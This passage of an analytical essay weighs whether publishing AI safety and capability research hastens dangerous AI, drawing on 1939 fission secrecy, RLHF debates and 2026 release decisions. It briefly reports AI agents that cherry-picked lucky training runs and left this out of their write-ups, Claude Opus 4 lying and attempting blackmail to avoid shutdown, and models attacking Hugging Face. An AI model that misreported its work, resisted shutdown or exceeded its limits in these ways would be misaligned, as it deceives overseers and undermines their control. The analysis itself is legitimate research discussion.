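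All such ideas could become easier to replace if AI systems could find them on request. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested this in October 2026 by asking two models to invent a training method as good as SDPO, which neither had seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. For the same training time, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

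Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Sol left this out of its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing, so people had to check every result. Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by rebuilding part of the method without crediting the source. Published ideas now reach AI research agents as well as people within months.

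This experiment covered one idea and a handful of models, and the field was moving quickly, but another experiment from 2026 had a similar result. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 each to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could search the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but they were bad at recognising dead ends.

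AI is improving faster at the parts of research that somebody can specify in advance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So if a theorist drops an idea, finding it is still mainly up to other people. Once they have found it, AI increasingly shortens the work of putting it to use, because much of that work is well-specified engineering.

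### Fission, 1939 and 1940

The classic attempt to withhold a dangerous idea began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When news came from Berlin at the start of 1939 that neutrons could split uranium, he saw at once that a chain reaction and a bomb might be possible if each split released more than one new neutron.

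On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris and suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. Within weeks Joliot's team and two groups at Columbia University, Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's, had found the extra neutrons. The Americans held their papers back, but Joliot's team published in March. When Szilard's allies repeated the request, the Paris team replied that it was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. The Americans then published too. In April the French announced an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, and later that month two Hamburg physicists told the German War Office that the latest work could lead to an enormously powerful explosive.

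Secrecy worked better in 1940, after war had broken out. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British colleagues protested. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, then arranged for journals to send papers on uranium to a committee that could delay them. A paper by Louis Turner, which suggested how common uranium might be turned into a new nuclear fuel, was not published until 1946. Others still had the idea, including two physicists in Cambridge and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who made a similar proposal in Germany in July 1940.

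Withholding a measurement may have achieved more. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it would not work, so the German project depended on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because another German physicist suspected the impurities and the army also considered the cost. Still, a reliable measurement takes equipment and care, so it is harder to reach independently than an idea, which can occur to anyone who has read the same journals. The AI equivalent of Fermi's measurement is the practical knowledge that companies gain from large training runs, which is probably easier to keep secret than a theoretical insight.

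Keeping research secret can also alert others to it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

Szilard had advantages that an AI theorist lacks. He knew exactly which result to keep secret, only a few laboratories could produce it, and most of the people he had to persuade feared the same enemy. His first attempt still failed within about two months.

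### Non-disclosure and the unilateralist's curse

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute adopted the most thorough policy in AI safety for withholding research. In November 2018 Nate Soares announced that the institute would keep most of its new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit for safety. The institute hoped to become less confused about how minds and goals work, and Soares thought this understanding could also help people build more capable systems.

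His other main reason was that researchers who worried about the consequences of an idea tended to shy away from having it. They reported thinking more freely in closed sessions, where they knew that nothing would be shared outside. In 2020 the institute said that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Few outsiders could judge whether the ideas would have been dangerous, or whether outside criticism would have improved them.

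Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg gave a more general reason for caution in a 2016 paper on what they call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people independently have the same idea, any one of them can publish it, and publishing would do harm. Each judges carefully but has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. Whether the idea is published then depends on the most optimistic person, and with n people the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

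| People with the idea | Chance that somebody publishes | Chance if one of them resolves never to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 86% |

If the five people voted and followed the majority, the chance of a harmful publication would fall from 41 percent to just under 1 percent. If the idea were beneficial, a majority with the same error rate would wrongly suppress it just under 1 percent of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend acting roughly as the group would decide, even when a vote is impossible. A researcher who thinks publication is safe, and learns that four capable colleagues have kept quiet about the same result, should treat their silence as evidence against that view. The silence is much weaker evidence if the colleagues never thought about the danger, or if all five people got their opinions from the same source.

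The last column shows that one person's silence lowers the risk less as more people have the idea. With 20 people, the reduction is only about 1.4 percentage points before rounding. Joliot's team was one of three with the crucial result, and once it decided to publish, the other two did too. Personal restraint does the most good when few people have an idea, and researchers need an agreement to hold back one that many people have.

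### The case against withholding

Silence also hinders safety research. Critics think the fear of advancing capabilities has kept people from pursuing concrete alignment ideas, many of which would not have advanced capabilities at all. They suspect that the lost safety work outweighs the benefit of any delay. No one has measured either, but the first claim fits what Soares observed among his own colleagues. The institute could address the fear by giving its staff a private place to think, but a student working alone has no such place and may drop the subject.

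Anxious people may also weigh the evidence unevenly, dismissing a remote benefit to safety as wishful thinking while taking an equally remote contribution to capabilities seriously. If the chance that a company adopts an idea is 1 in 10,000, a theorist who withholds it as if it were a new transformer loses useful criticism and barely reduces the risk. Hübotter and colleagues thank a reader at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Tencent for finding an error in their mathematics, so publication both spread their method to another country's AI industry and helped them correct it.

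The most common objection is that companies will find whatever ideas they need. This objection is strongest for ideas that lie on every plausible route to AGI, since many well-paid people are already looking for them. But some safety researchers see this as a reason to keep quiet. If someone else is going to publish the idea anyway, they lose little by waiting, and they can discuss whatever depends on it afterwards.

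Withholding an idea works only if the safety research that depends on it can wait, and on Soares's account of serial time, some of it can't. If an idea would start ten years of such work, withholding it for three years delays the end of that work by three years, which is worthwhile only if it delays AGI by more than three years. Sharing the idea privately with a few safety researchers would let them start at once, but more people could then publish it by mistake.

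## Safety research that also raises capability or hastens release

Safety researchers want companies to use their work, whereas a theorist may hope that nobody applies a dangerous result. But a company may use safety research for its own reasons. A safety method that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use brings in customers, whose money pays for stronger models. A method that fixes an embarrassing fault may add nothing to capability and still do harm if the fault was the company's only reason for not releasing a dangerous system.

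### What RLHF does

The best-known safety method that also improved products is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company typically uses it like this:

1. Engineers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The model can then continue any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions.
2. People write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate them.
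3. The model writes several answers to each of many new questions, and people choose the ones they prefer.
4. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices.
5. The first model answers many more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A company that relies on imitation alone stops after step 2. The later steps help because people can recognise a good answer more easily than write one, and because the reward model can score far more answers than people could read.

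In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He never thought RLHF would be enough, because people struggle to judge the consequences of what a capable model does, and because a model might behave well in training and later turn on its users too fast for anyone to stop it. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper flaws. He wanted to show that it worked so that people would start addressing those flaws. RLHF also shares many parts with more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges.

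Critics said RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano thinks the effect was small, because imitation works nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it affected their profits. He also thinks it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones.

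In a footnote he added later, Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. That is about a day per year of work, more than a hundred times the 10.5 minutes for the average researcher in the earlier example.

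### Whether RLHF brought the investment boom forward

Christiano published his defence, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. A commenter named Oliver argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

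Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and let anybody use it when few people realised how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. After Oliver explained that he was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 percent. He estimated that without the release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and saw some chance that the race would have much larger effects.

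Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF accounts for half of Oliver's figure, it sped up AI by four to eight weeks. In the earlier example, a year's delay lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so a speedup of four to eight weeks would raise it by 0.08 to 0.15 points. On these assumptions, and leaving aside any lives that earlier AI would save, RLHF did more good than harm if it lowered the risk by more than that in other ways.

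The participants also looked for evidence of how much RLHF had contributed. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and had used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons of the two that showed a real but modest difference. But the newer model may also have had different training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

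A second piece of evidence came in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for its aggressive replies. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Oliver concluded that RLHF was what made a chatbot sellable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Someone else suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but prevents many of its worst ones, which matter most to companies deciding whether to release a product. If that is right, comparisons of average quality understate RLHF's commercial importance.

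A commenter on a later copy of *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by raising capability if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most scientific work matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that a harmful side effect still has to be weighed against the benefits.

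This is a fair answer, but replaceability reduces the benefits of RLHF as well as its harms. Christiano's case therefore depends on the early years having helped safety more than they helped products. He says they did, because his team was working on RLHF before it had much commercial value. However, he concedes that the more ambitious methods didn't work well on models like GPT-3 and only began to work later. He had underestimated how large a model they needed by a factor of about 100, so the head start helped safety less than he had hoped. In his view, the stronger criticism of safety-minded researchers is that some of them helped to train large language models.

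### Weighing capability gains against safety gains

Conjecture objected that even a small step has large effects if it comes early, because progress compounds. A commenter asked for the equation behind this. If capability x grows exponentially (dx/dt = kx), a sudden gain brings every later level forward by exactly the time that the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. If capability doubles every year, a 1 percent gain makes later levels arrive about five days sooner, whether the gain comes early or late.

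An early gain saves more time than a later one if growth is faster than exponential. Suppose that growth is proportional to x² and AGI is ten years away. A gain of 1 percent then brings AGI about 36 days closer, compared with less than four days if AGI is only a year away. The early gain saves more time because progress is slower early on, and the field would have taken the same 36 days to make that gain by itself. The estimate should therefore still be of how long everybody else would have taken.

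Some of the time lost to faster progress may also be regained later. One commenter guessed that making AI a year more advanced today would bring AGI only half a year closer, because improving chips and training new researchers would still take time. The field would lose a year of work with weaker systems and gain half a year with stronger ones. If time with stronger systems is worth twice as much to safety, the loss and gain cancel out. The commenter still thought that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3.

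Another comment on Conjecture's essay estimates how much these side effects take away from the value of safety research in general. It multiplies three factors:

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety, divided by the number of all AI researchers. The commenter puts it at 1 to 10 percent.
- B is how much these safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects when choosing projects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The guess is 10 percent.
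- C is the harm from bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. The guess is 10, because haste also cuts short everything else the world does to prepare.

In a month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress and bring capabilities forward by A × B months. Each month of that acceleration does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so the harm from side effects is A × B × C times the benefit, or 1 to 10 percent of it. The commenter's final estimate is nearer 1 percent, mainly because better chips, experience with products and other influences also bring AGI closer, so research accounts for less than 30 percent of the total progress towards it.

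The first two rows of the table use the commenter's own figures, and the others are less favourable.

| A | B | C | Side effects as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 50 | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |

Safety research is net negative when the last column exceeds 100 percent. The commenter believes that many people in the safety community put B at about 100 percent, and at ten times that for good alignment work. If B were above 100 percent, safety researchers would advance capabilities more by accident than they could on purpose. That could be true of a single discovery but is hard to believe of a whole field. C is just as uncertain. If Soares is right that serial time is the bottleneck, a month of ordinary safety research may be worth very little and a month of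 lost time a great deal, so C could be far above 10. The commenter thinks Soares gave no real evidence for this.

An average can also hide large differences between projects. Suppose that A is 10 percent, C is 10, and a field has ten equally useful projects, of which nine have no effect on capabilities and one has a B of 100 percent. The average B is then 10 percent, and the side effects cancel only a tenth of the field's benefit. But they cancel the entire benefit of that one project, so dropping it would lose nothing on balance. The estimate is therefore a good answer to people who avoid safety research altogether for fear of helping capabilities, but a poor defence of any particular project, including RLHF.

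The commenter does not think researchers should avoid every topic with side effects. Ruling out 30 percent of topics would reduce results by more than 30 percent, because researchers would crowd into the remaining ones. The commenter also suspects that many critics think the safety research in question doesn't work, in which case they should argue about whether it works.

### Which safety measures rise with capability

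Nobody has measured B, but there is related evidence on which safety scores improve by themselves as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into one capability score, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models. It then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. A correlation of 100 percent means the benchmark ranks the models in the same order as capability does, and −100 percent means the reverse order. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5 percent.

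| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
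| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could use these benchmarks for "safetywashing", presenting a more capable model as progress on safety. They asked designers of new benchmarks to report the correlation.

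These figures show how capability affects safety scores, whereas B is about how safety research affects capability. They are still useful for choosing projects. If a score rises with capability, companies will probably improve it while making better products, so a safety researcher's contribution is easy to replace. Problems that get worse as models improve need dedicated work. A benchmark's stated purpose is a poor guide to whether its score will rise with capability. For example, a model that can recognise immoral behaviour scores well on ETHICS but may still behave immorally.

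Two years later, Desai, Truong and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found much the same pattern (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026). Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The exceptions were refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal, which means rejecting harmless ones. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024. Accuracy on a bias test called BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. The format of the tests may explain part of the pattern, because scores on benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge also tended to correlate with one another.

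Scores on benchmarks that measure what models do, rather than what they know, seem to depend less on capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. After adjusting for general knowledge, it found no further link between success at ordinary tasks and any of the three safety scores with broad coverage.

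A benchmark can be independent of capability and still be poor, however. Those three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently, and on one of them, R-Judge, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. Good conduct evidently doesn't follow automatically from capability, so work on it is harder to replace than work on what models know about ethics. But researchers still need better ways to tell whether such work has succeeded.

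### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai's argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* would apply even to safety research that added nothing to capability. He calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and "illegible" if they can't. His argument has five steps:

1. Some serious safety problems are visible to these decision-makers, and others are hidden from them.
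2. They will not release a system, or allow its release, while a visible problem remains unsolved.
3. They may well release it while hidden problems remain unsolved.
4. Solving the visible problems therefore brings the release forward.
5. This leaves less time to solve the hidden ones, which may be just as deadly.

Wei Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has little value or does harm. He also concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. He reached this view while trying to understand why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though Dai had long wanted more philosophers in the field. He realised he wanted them to work on the hidden problems.

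Suppose a system will be technically ready in year 5, and researchers will solve its visible problems in year 8 and its hidden problems in year 10. A proposed project would solve the visible problems in year 6 instead.

| | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait until visible problems are solved | Release in year 8, two years before the hidden problems are solved | Release in year 6, four years before the hidden problems are solved |
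| Leaders release as soon as the system is ready | Release in year 5, with visible problems for three years and hidden ones for five | Release in year 5, with visible problems for one year and hidden ones for five |

The project does harm if leaders would wait for the visible problems to be solved (top row) and good if they wouldn't (bottom row), so whether it is harmful on balance depends on premise 2, which one commenter called the halt assumption. Several commenters doubted this premise, and one remarked that people with the right incentives can be amazingly good at not noticing obvious problems. If the project adds 6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe when leaders wait and removes 10 when they don't, it is worth doing unless the chance that they wait is above 62.5 percent. The project also does no harm if the visible problems would have been solved before year 5 without it,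 because the release date then depends only on when the system is ready.

Christiano's defence of RLHF contains another objection, as Wei Dai acknowledges. Researchers may have to solve visible problems, such as aligning current models, before they can solve less visible ones, such as aligning systems that people can no longer supervise. Suppose that the hidden problems in the example need two years of work that can't begin until the visible ones are solved. The project then brings both solutions forward by two years. Leaders who wait will release the system in year 6, and the hidden problems will be solved in year 8, so the system will still be in use for two years before they are solved. In this case the project does no harm but brings no benefit. Leaders who don't wait will release in year 5 either way, and the hidden problems will be solved three years after release instead of five. Wei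 Dai would also ask Christiano whether there are problems even less visible than the ones he has in mind, which would be safer and more valuable to work on.

The argument also resembles refusing to do good because others may respond badly, as a participant in the November 2025 exchange complained. Drivers may go faster when they wear seat belts, but nobody thinks engineers should have left the belts out. Safety work in most industries has reduced total danger without much thought about such reactions. Defenders of the argument answer that carmakers understand their cars and can learn from each crash, whereas a company can build an AI system without understanding it, and a single failure may be impossible to reverse. This is a reason to treat AI differently, but only for problems that people can't fix after release. One commenter thought that most of the problems Wei Dai raised could wait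 until after AGI if the AGI let people correct it. When Wei Dai replied that he worried human morality is itself unreliable, the commenter granted that somebody would still have to decide when and how to correct the AGI.

Others worried about what researchers would do instead. A sceptic suggested that visible problems may be visible because they matter more. If so, Wei Dai's advice would draw scarce talent away from urgent work and into fruitless speculation. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists Wei Dai's own examples of hidden problems. AI might give people powers that corrupt their values, or might manipulate them without anybody intending it. Human morality may owe much to competition for status, so an AI that served it faithfully could produce frightening results. The list does not show whether the sceptic is right, because it is hard to tell whether a problem is neglected for good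 reason.

One commenter thought the situation was worse than Wei Dai had described, because methods that solve visible problems often worsen hidden ones. The commenter's main example was RLHF, which trains models to produce answers that look good to evaluators and so may leave only the faults that evaluators can't detect. Christiano had answered a similar criticism in 2023, arguing that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak evaluators, and study what goes wrong. He also expected that companies without RLHF would have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes.

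### When a safer system is a reason to release it

An earlier argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any hidden problems. Suppose a company will release a system once the risk of catastrophe falls below 5 percent. That threshold is far too high for society, but the company bears only a small part of the loss if humanity dies out. While the risk is 20 percent, the system stays in the laboratory. If safety research lowers the risk to 4 percent, the company releases the system, and the danger to the world rises from almost nothing to 4 percent. Further research that lowers the risk from 4 to 1 percent is clearly good.

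Research causes this kind of harm only if it brings the risk below the company's threshold for release and the company would otherwise have kept waiting. If the company or a rival would have lost patience and released the system a year later with its 20 percent risk, the research prevented four fifths of the danger.

The threshold matters most if small failures disappear long before large ones begin. A company can't sell a household robot that occasionally kills a baby, so it has to fix that fault. Once it does, the robot sells well, and the company may trust its next, much stronger system because of the first one's record. If the stronger system fails in an entirely different way, the earlier safety work will have made the company richer and overconfident, but that work still helps if the new failures are larger versions of the familiar ones.

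Wei Dai thinks exposing hidden problems one at a time is close to hopeless. He thinks it may be better for researchers to try to convince leaders that there are probably serious problems that neither they nor their advisers can see, so solving the visible ones is not enough to justify a release. A leader who believed this would also have reason to distrust an estimate of 4 percent, since it could cover only the dangers somebody had thought of.

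## When harm depends on other people's decisions to use or release a system

Wei Dai's argument depends on a prediction about company leaders, and so does much of the case against capabilities work. An expected-value calculation assigns a probability to each of the leaders' likely responses, as it does to any other outcome.

Suppose that a gain in capability is worth +10 if everyone waits until the new system is safe, and −100 if somebody rushes. If p is the chance that somebody rushes, the expected value is

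10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p,

which is zero when p is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. At 5 percent the gain is worth +4.5, and at 15 percent it is worth −6.5. Researchers who say that their work would be harmless in responsible hands are talking about the +10, and they still need an estimate of p.

The work can also change p. A more capable system earns more money and worries competitors, which gives everyone a stronger reason to hurry. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) notes that competition can push companies into decisions they might otherwise avoid, because executives fear that restraint will lose them the lead. Someone who based the 5 percent on how companies handled earlier, less valuable systems would get the sign of the net effect wrong if the new gain raised p to 15 percent.

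So far, a rush has been possible only if the researcher does the work. Suppose instead that a dangerous system already exists, and that a rush would cause a loss of 100 with or without the new work. Let p₀ be the chance of a rush without the work and p₁ the chance with it. The work is then worth doing if 10 − 110p₁ is greater than −100p₀, that is, if p₁ is below (1 + 10p₀)/11.

| Chance of a rush without the work | Highest acceptable chance with the work | Room for an increase |
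|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% | 9.1 points |
| 5% | 13.6% | 8.6 points |
| 20% | 27.3% | 7.3 points |
| 50% | 54.5% | 4.5 points |
| 90% | 90.9% | 0.9 points |

The top row is the original example. The lower rows have a higher chance of disaster, but that is not an argument against the work, because most of that chance would exist anyway. However, the work can add less risk before it becomes net negative, since its benefit arrives only if nobody rushes. When disaster is already 90 percent likely, adding a single percentage point is enough.

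### When "good things are good" is a sound rule

In general, the break-even chance of a bad response is the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the loss. If the loss equals the benefit, the improvement is worth making unless a bad response is more likely than not. If the loss is ten times the benefit, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 11, and if it is a thousand times the benefit, to about 0.1 percent.

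Most improvements belong near the top of that range. A better spreadsheet program may lead some managers to trust bad forecasts, but the damage is modest and they can learn from it. "Good things are good" is sensible advice in such cases. It also guards against a common error, because a clever person can imagine people responding badly to almost any improvement and seldom spends as long imagining good responses.

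The rule fails when one irreversible bad response would outweigh many good ones, especially if the improvement itself makes that response more likely. On the figures above, capabilities researchers who trust others with safety are in effect claiming to be more than 10/11 sure that everyone will wait. They may be right, but everybody wanting a safe and capable AI in the end is weak evidence that everyone will wait, because people who share a goal can still race each other towards it. Anyone who objects to safety work because leaders will respond badly also needs to estimate the probability of that response.

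### What people could do and what they will do

A puzzle in ethics separates the two. The philosopher Holly Smith published the first version in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the best-known one in 1986. In the 1986 version, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and the book will get no review, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less qualified will write it.

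Actualists think he ought to decline, because they judge each option by what would actually happen if he took it. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because the best course open to him is to accept and then write the review, which he could do if not for his own character.

Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they also thought that the reviewer ought to accept and then write the review. To the complaint that he can't both decline and do this, they replied that if he did accept and write, accepting would not lead to a missing review, so the duty to decline would disappear. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a philosophy blog post, objects that this works only if his failure is certain. If failure is only very likely, it was still very likely even if he does write, so the reason to decline remains. The post concludes that he should simply decline, because nobody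 can perform a whole sequence of acts at once and he can decide only on his next one. An expected-value calculation supports this. If a written review is worth 10, a broken promise −100 and declining 0, he should accept only if he is more than 10/11 sure that he will write.

The case is about one person's own later choices. Woodard explains in *What's wrong with possibilism* that most of the dispute disappears when somebody else makes the later choice. He imagines Smith, who must choose first, and Jones, who could then bring about the best outcome but would bring about the worst. Possibilists consider what could happen later only for Smith's own choices, and they agree with actualists that Smith should go by what Jones would do. A capabilities researcher is in Smith's position and a company's leaders are in Jones's, so neither camp would let the researcher rely on the leaders to decide wisely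 just because they could.

Rule consequentialists judge acts by the set of rules that would have the best results. A researcher could therefore argue that the best rules tell researchers to do good research and leaders to release it responsibly, and that each group should follow its own rules. But according to Woodard, all the leading versions of rule consequentialism make exceptions when the stakes are very high. A risk of human extinction would surely justify an exception. Woodard adds that even Robert Nozick, who was almost uncompromising about rights, took the possibility of such exceptions seriously.

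The original puzzle does apply directly to a company that trains a dangerous model and intends to hold it back, because the company is then predicting its own conduct. Its leaders may sincerely mean to wait and still be able to foresee that investors and rivals will wear down their resolve. Unlike Smith, they can bind themselves in advance, for example by giving an outside body the power to block a release.

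### The decisions between a trained model and harm

Several groups of people make decisions about deployment that can let a trained model do damage, and some of these groups have no connection with the company that built it.

| Decision | Who makes it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Research managers and their staff | The model misbehaves before outsiders know it exists |
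| Security of the weights | The company's security team, and anyone who tries to steal them | A thief gets the model and can remove its safeguards |
| Release to customers | The company's leaders | They release it before they understand or control it |
| Open publication of the weights | The company's leaders, once | Anyone can alter the model, and nobody can recall it |
| Customers' use | Customers, within limits the company enforces | Somebody misuses the model or relies on it carelessly |
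| State intervention | Ministers and officials | They act too late, or press for fewer limits |

Companies can use a model intensively without releasing it. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. Customers and competitors could have judged its safety only from what Anthropic chose to publish.

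A thief needs only a model's weights to run a copy of it. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, the consultancy Gladstone AI told the US State Department in a 2024 report that many technical staff at frontier companies privately thought their employers' security could not withstand a sustained attack by a skilled thief. The companies have since taken the problem more seriously. Anthropic recently delayed the initial training of a model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

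If a model's weights are published, nobody needs to steal them. No company or government can then control the model, but defenders can use it too. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an openly published Chinese model helped with the defence when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

If the company keeps the weights to itself, it can monitor how customers use the model and cut off those who misuse it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped scientists from using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and had disrupted an Iran-linked user who wanted help choosing targets among US naval forces (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). These cases show that Anthropic can catch some misuse, but not how much it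 misses.

Governments can tighten or loosen limits on how AI systems are used or released. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Anthropic's refusal therefore affected which company supplied the technology more than whether the military got it.

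A model can do damage inside the company, after a theft, or after a release, so harm can occur without every one of these decisions going wrong. If each of these three routes had an independent 4 percent chance of leading to the −100 in the example, the total chance would be 11.5 percent. That exceeds 1 in 11, so the work would be net negative even though everyone involved could truthfully say that their own part was 96 percent safe.

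### Whether leaders wait when they can see a problem

The release decision has attracted the most attention, partly because the argument against solving visible problems depends on the halt assumption. This is the assumption that decision-makers will hold a system back while they can see an unsolved safety problem in it. Taken literally, it is false. In tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied and tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The company placed it on the third of four risk levels, higher than any of its earlier models, and added safeguards, according to Holod's *СМИ* (2025), which cites reporting by Axios. It then released the model. That July, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI.

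The weaker claim that leaders delay or restrict a system when they see a serious problem fits the events of 2026 much better. In April Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model only to selected technology and security companies, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company refused to release it publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. By June it was offering the public Fable 5, a version of Mythos with such safeguards, which restricted the underlying model's hacking ability but did not remove it.

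OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is harder to reconcile with even the weaker version. In August the company slowed the release because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. About three weeks later it announced that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly, with the strongest of these abilities initially limited to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Neither this finding nor the testers' doubts about the model's safety prevented the release.

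The best evidence that developers will halt unsafe models is OpenAI's decision in September to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off behind the model's failure to stay within its instructions. A model that stops at every obstacle looks lazy, and GPT-6.1 was less lazy than its predecessors. Nobody outside the company forced the cancellation, but the fault would also have annoyed paying customers, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked and only safety researchers feared.

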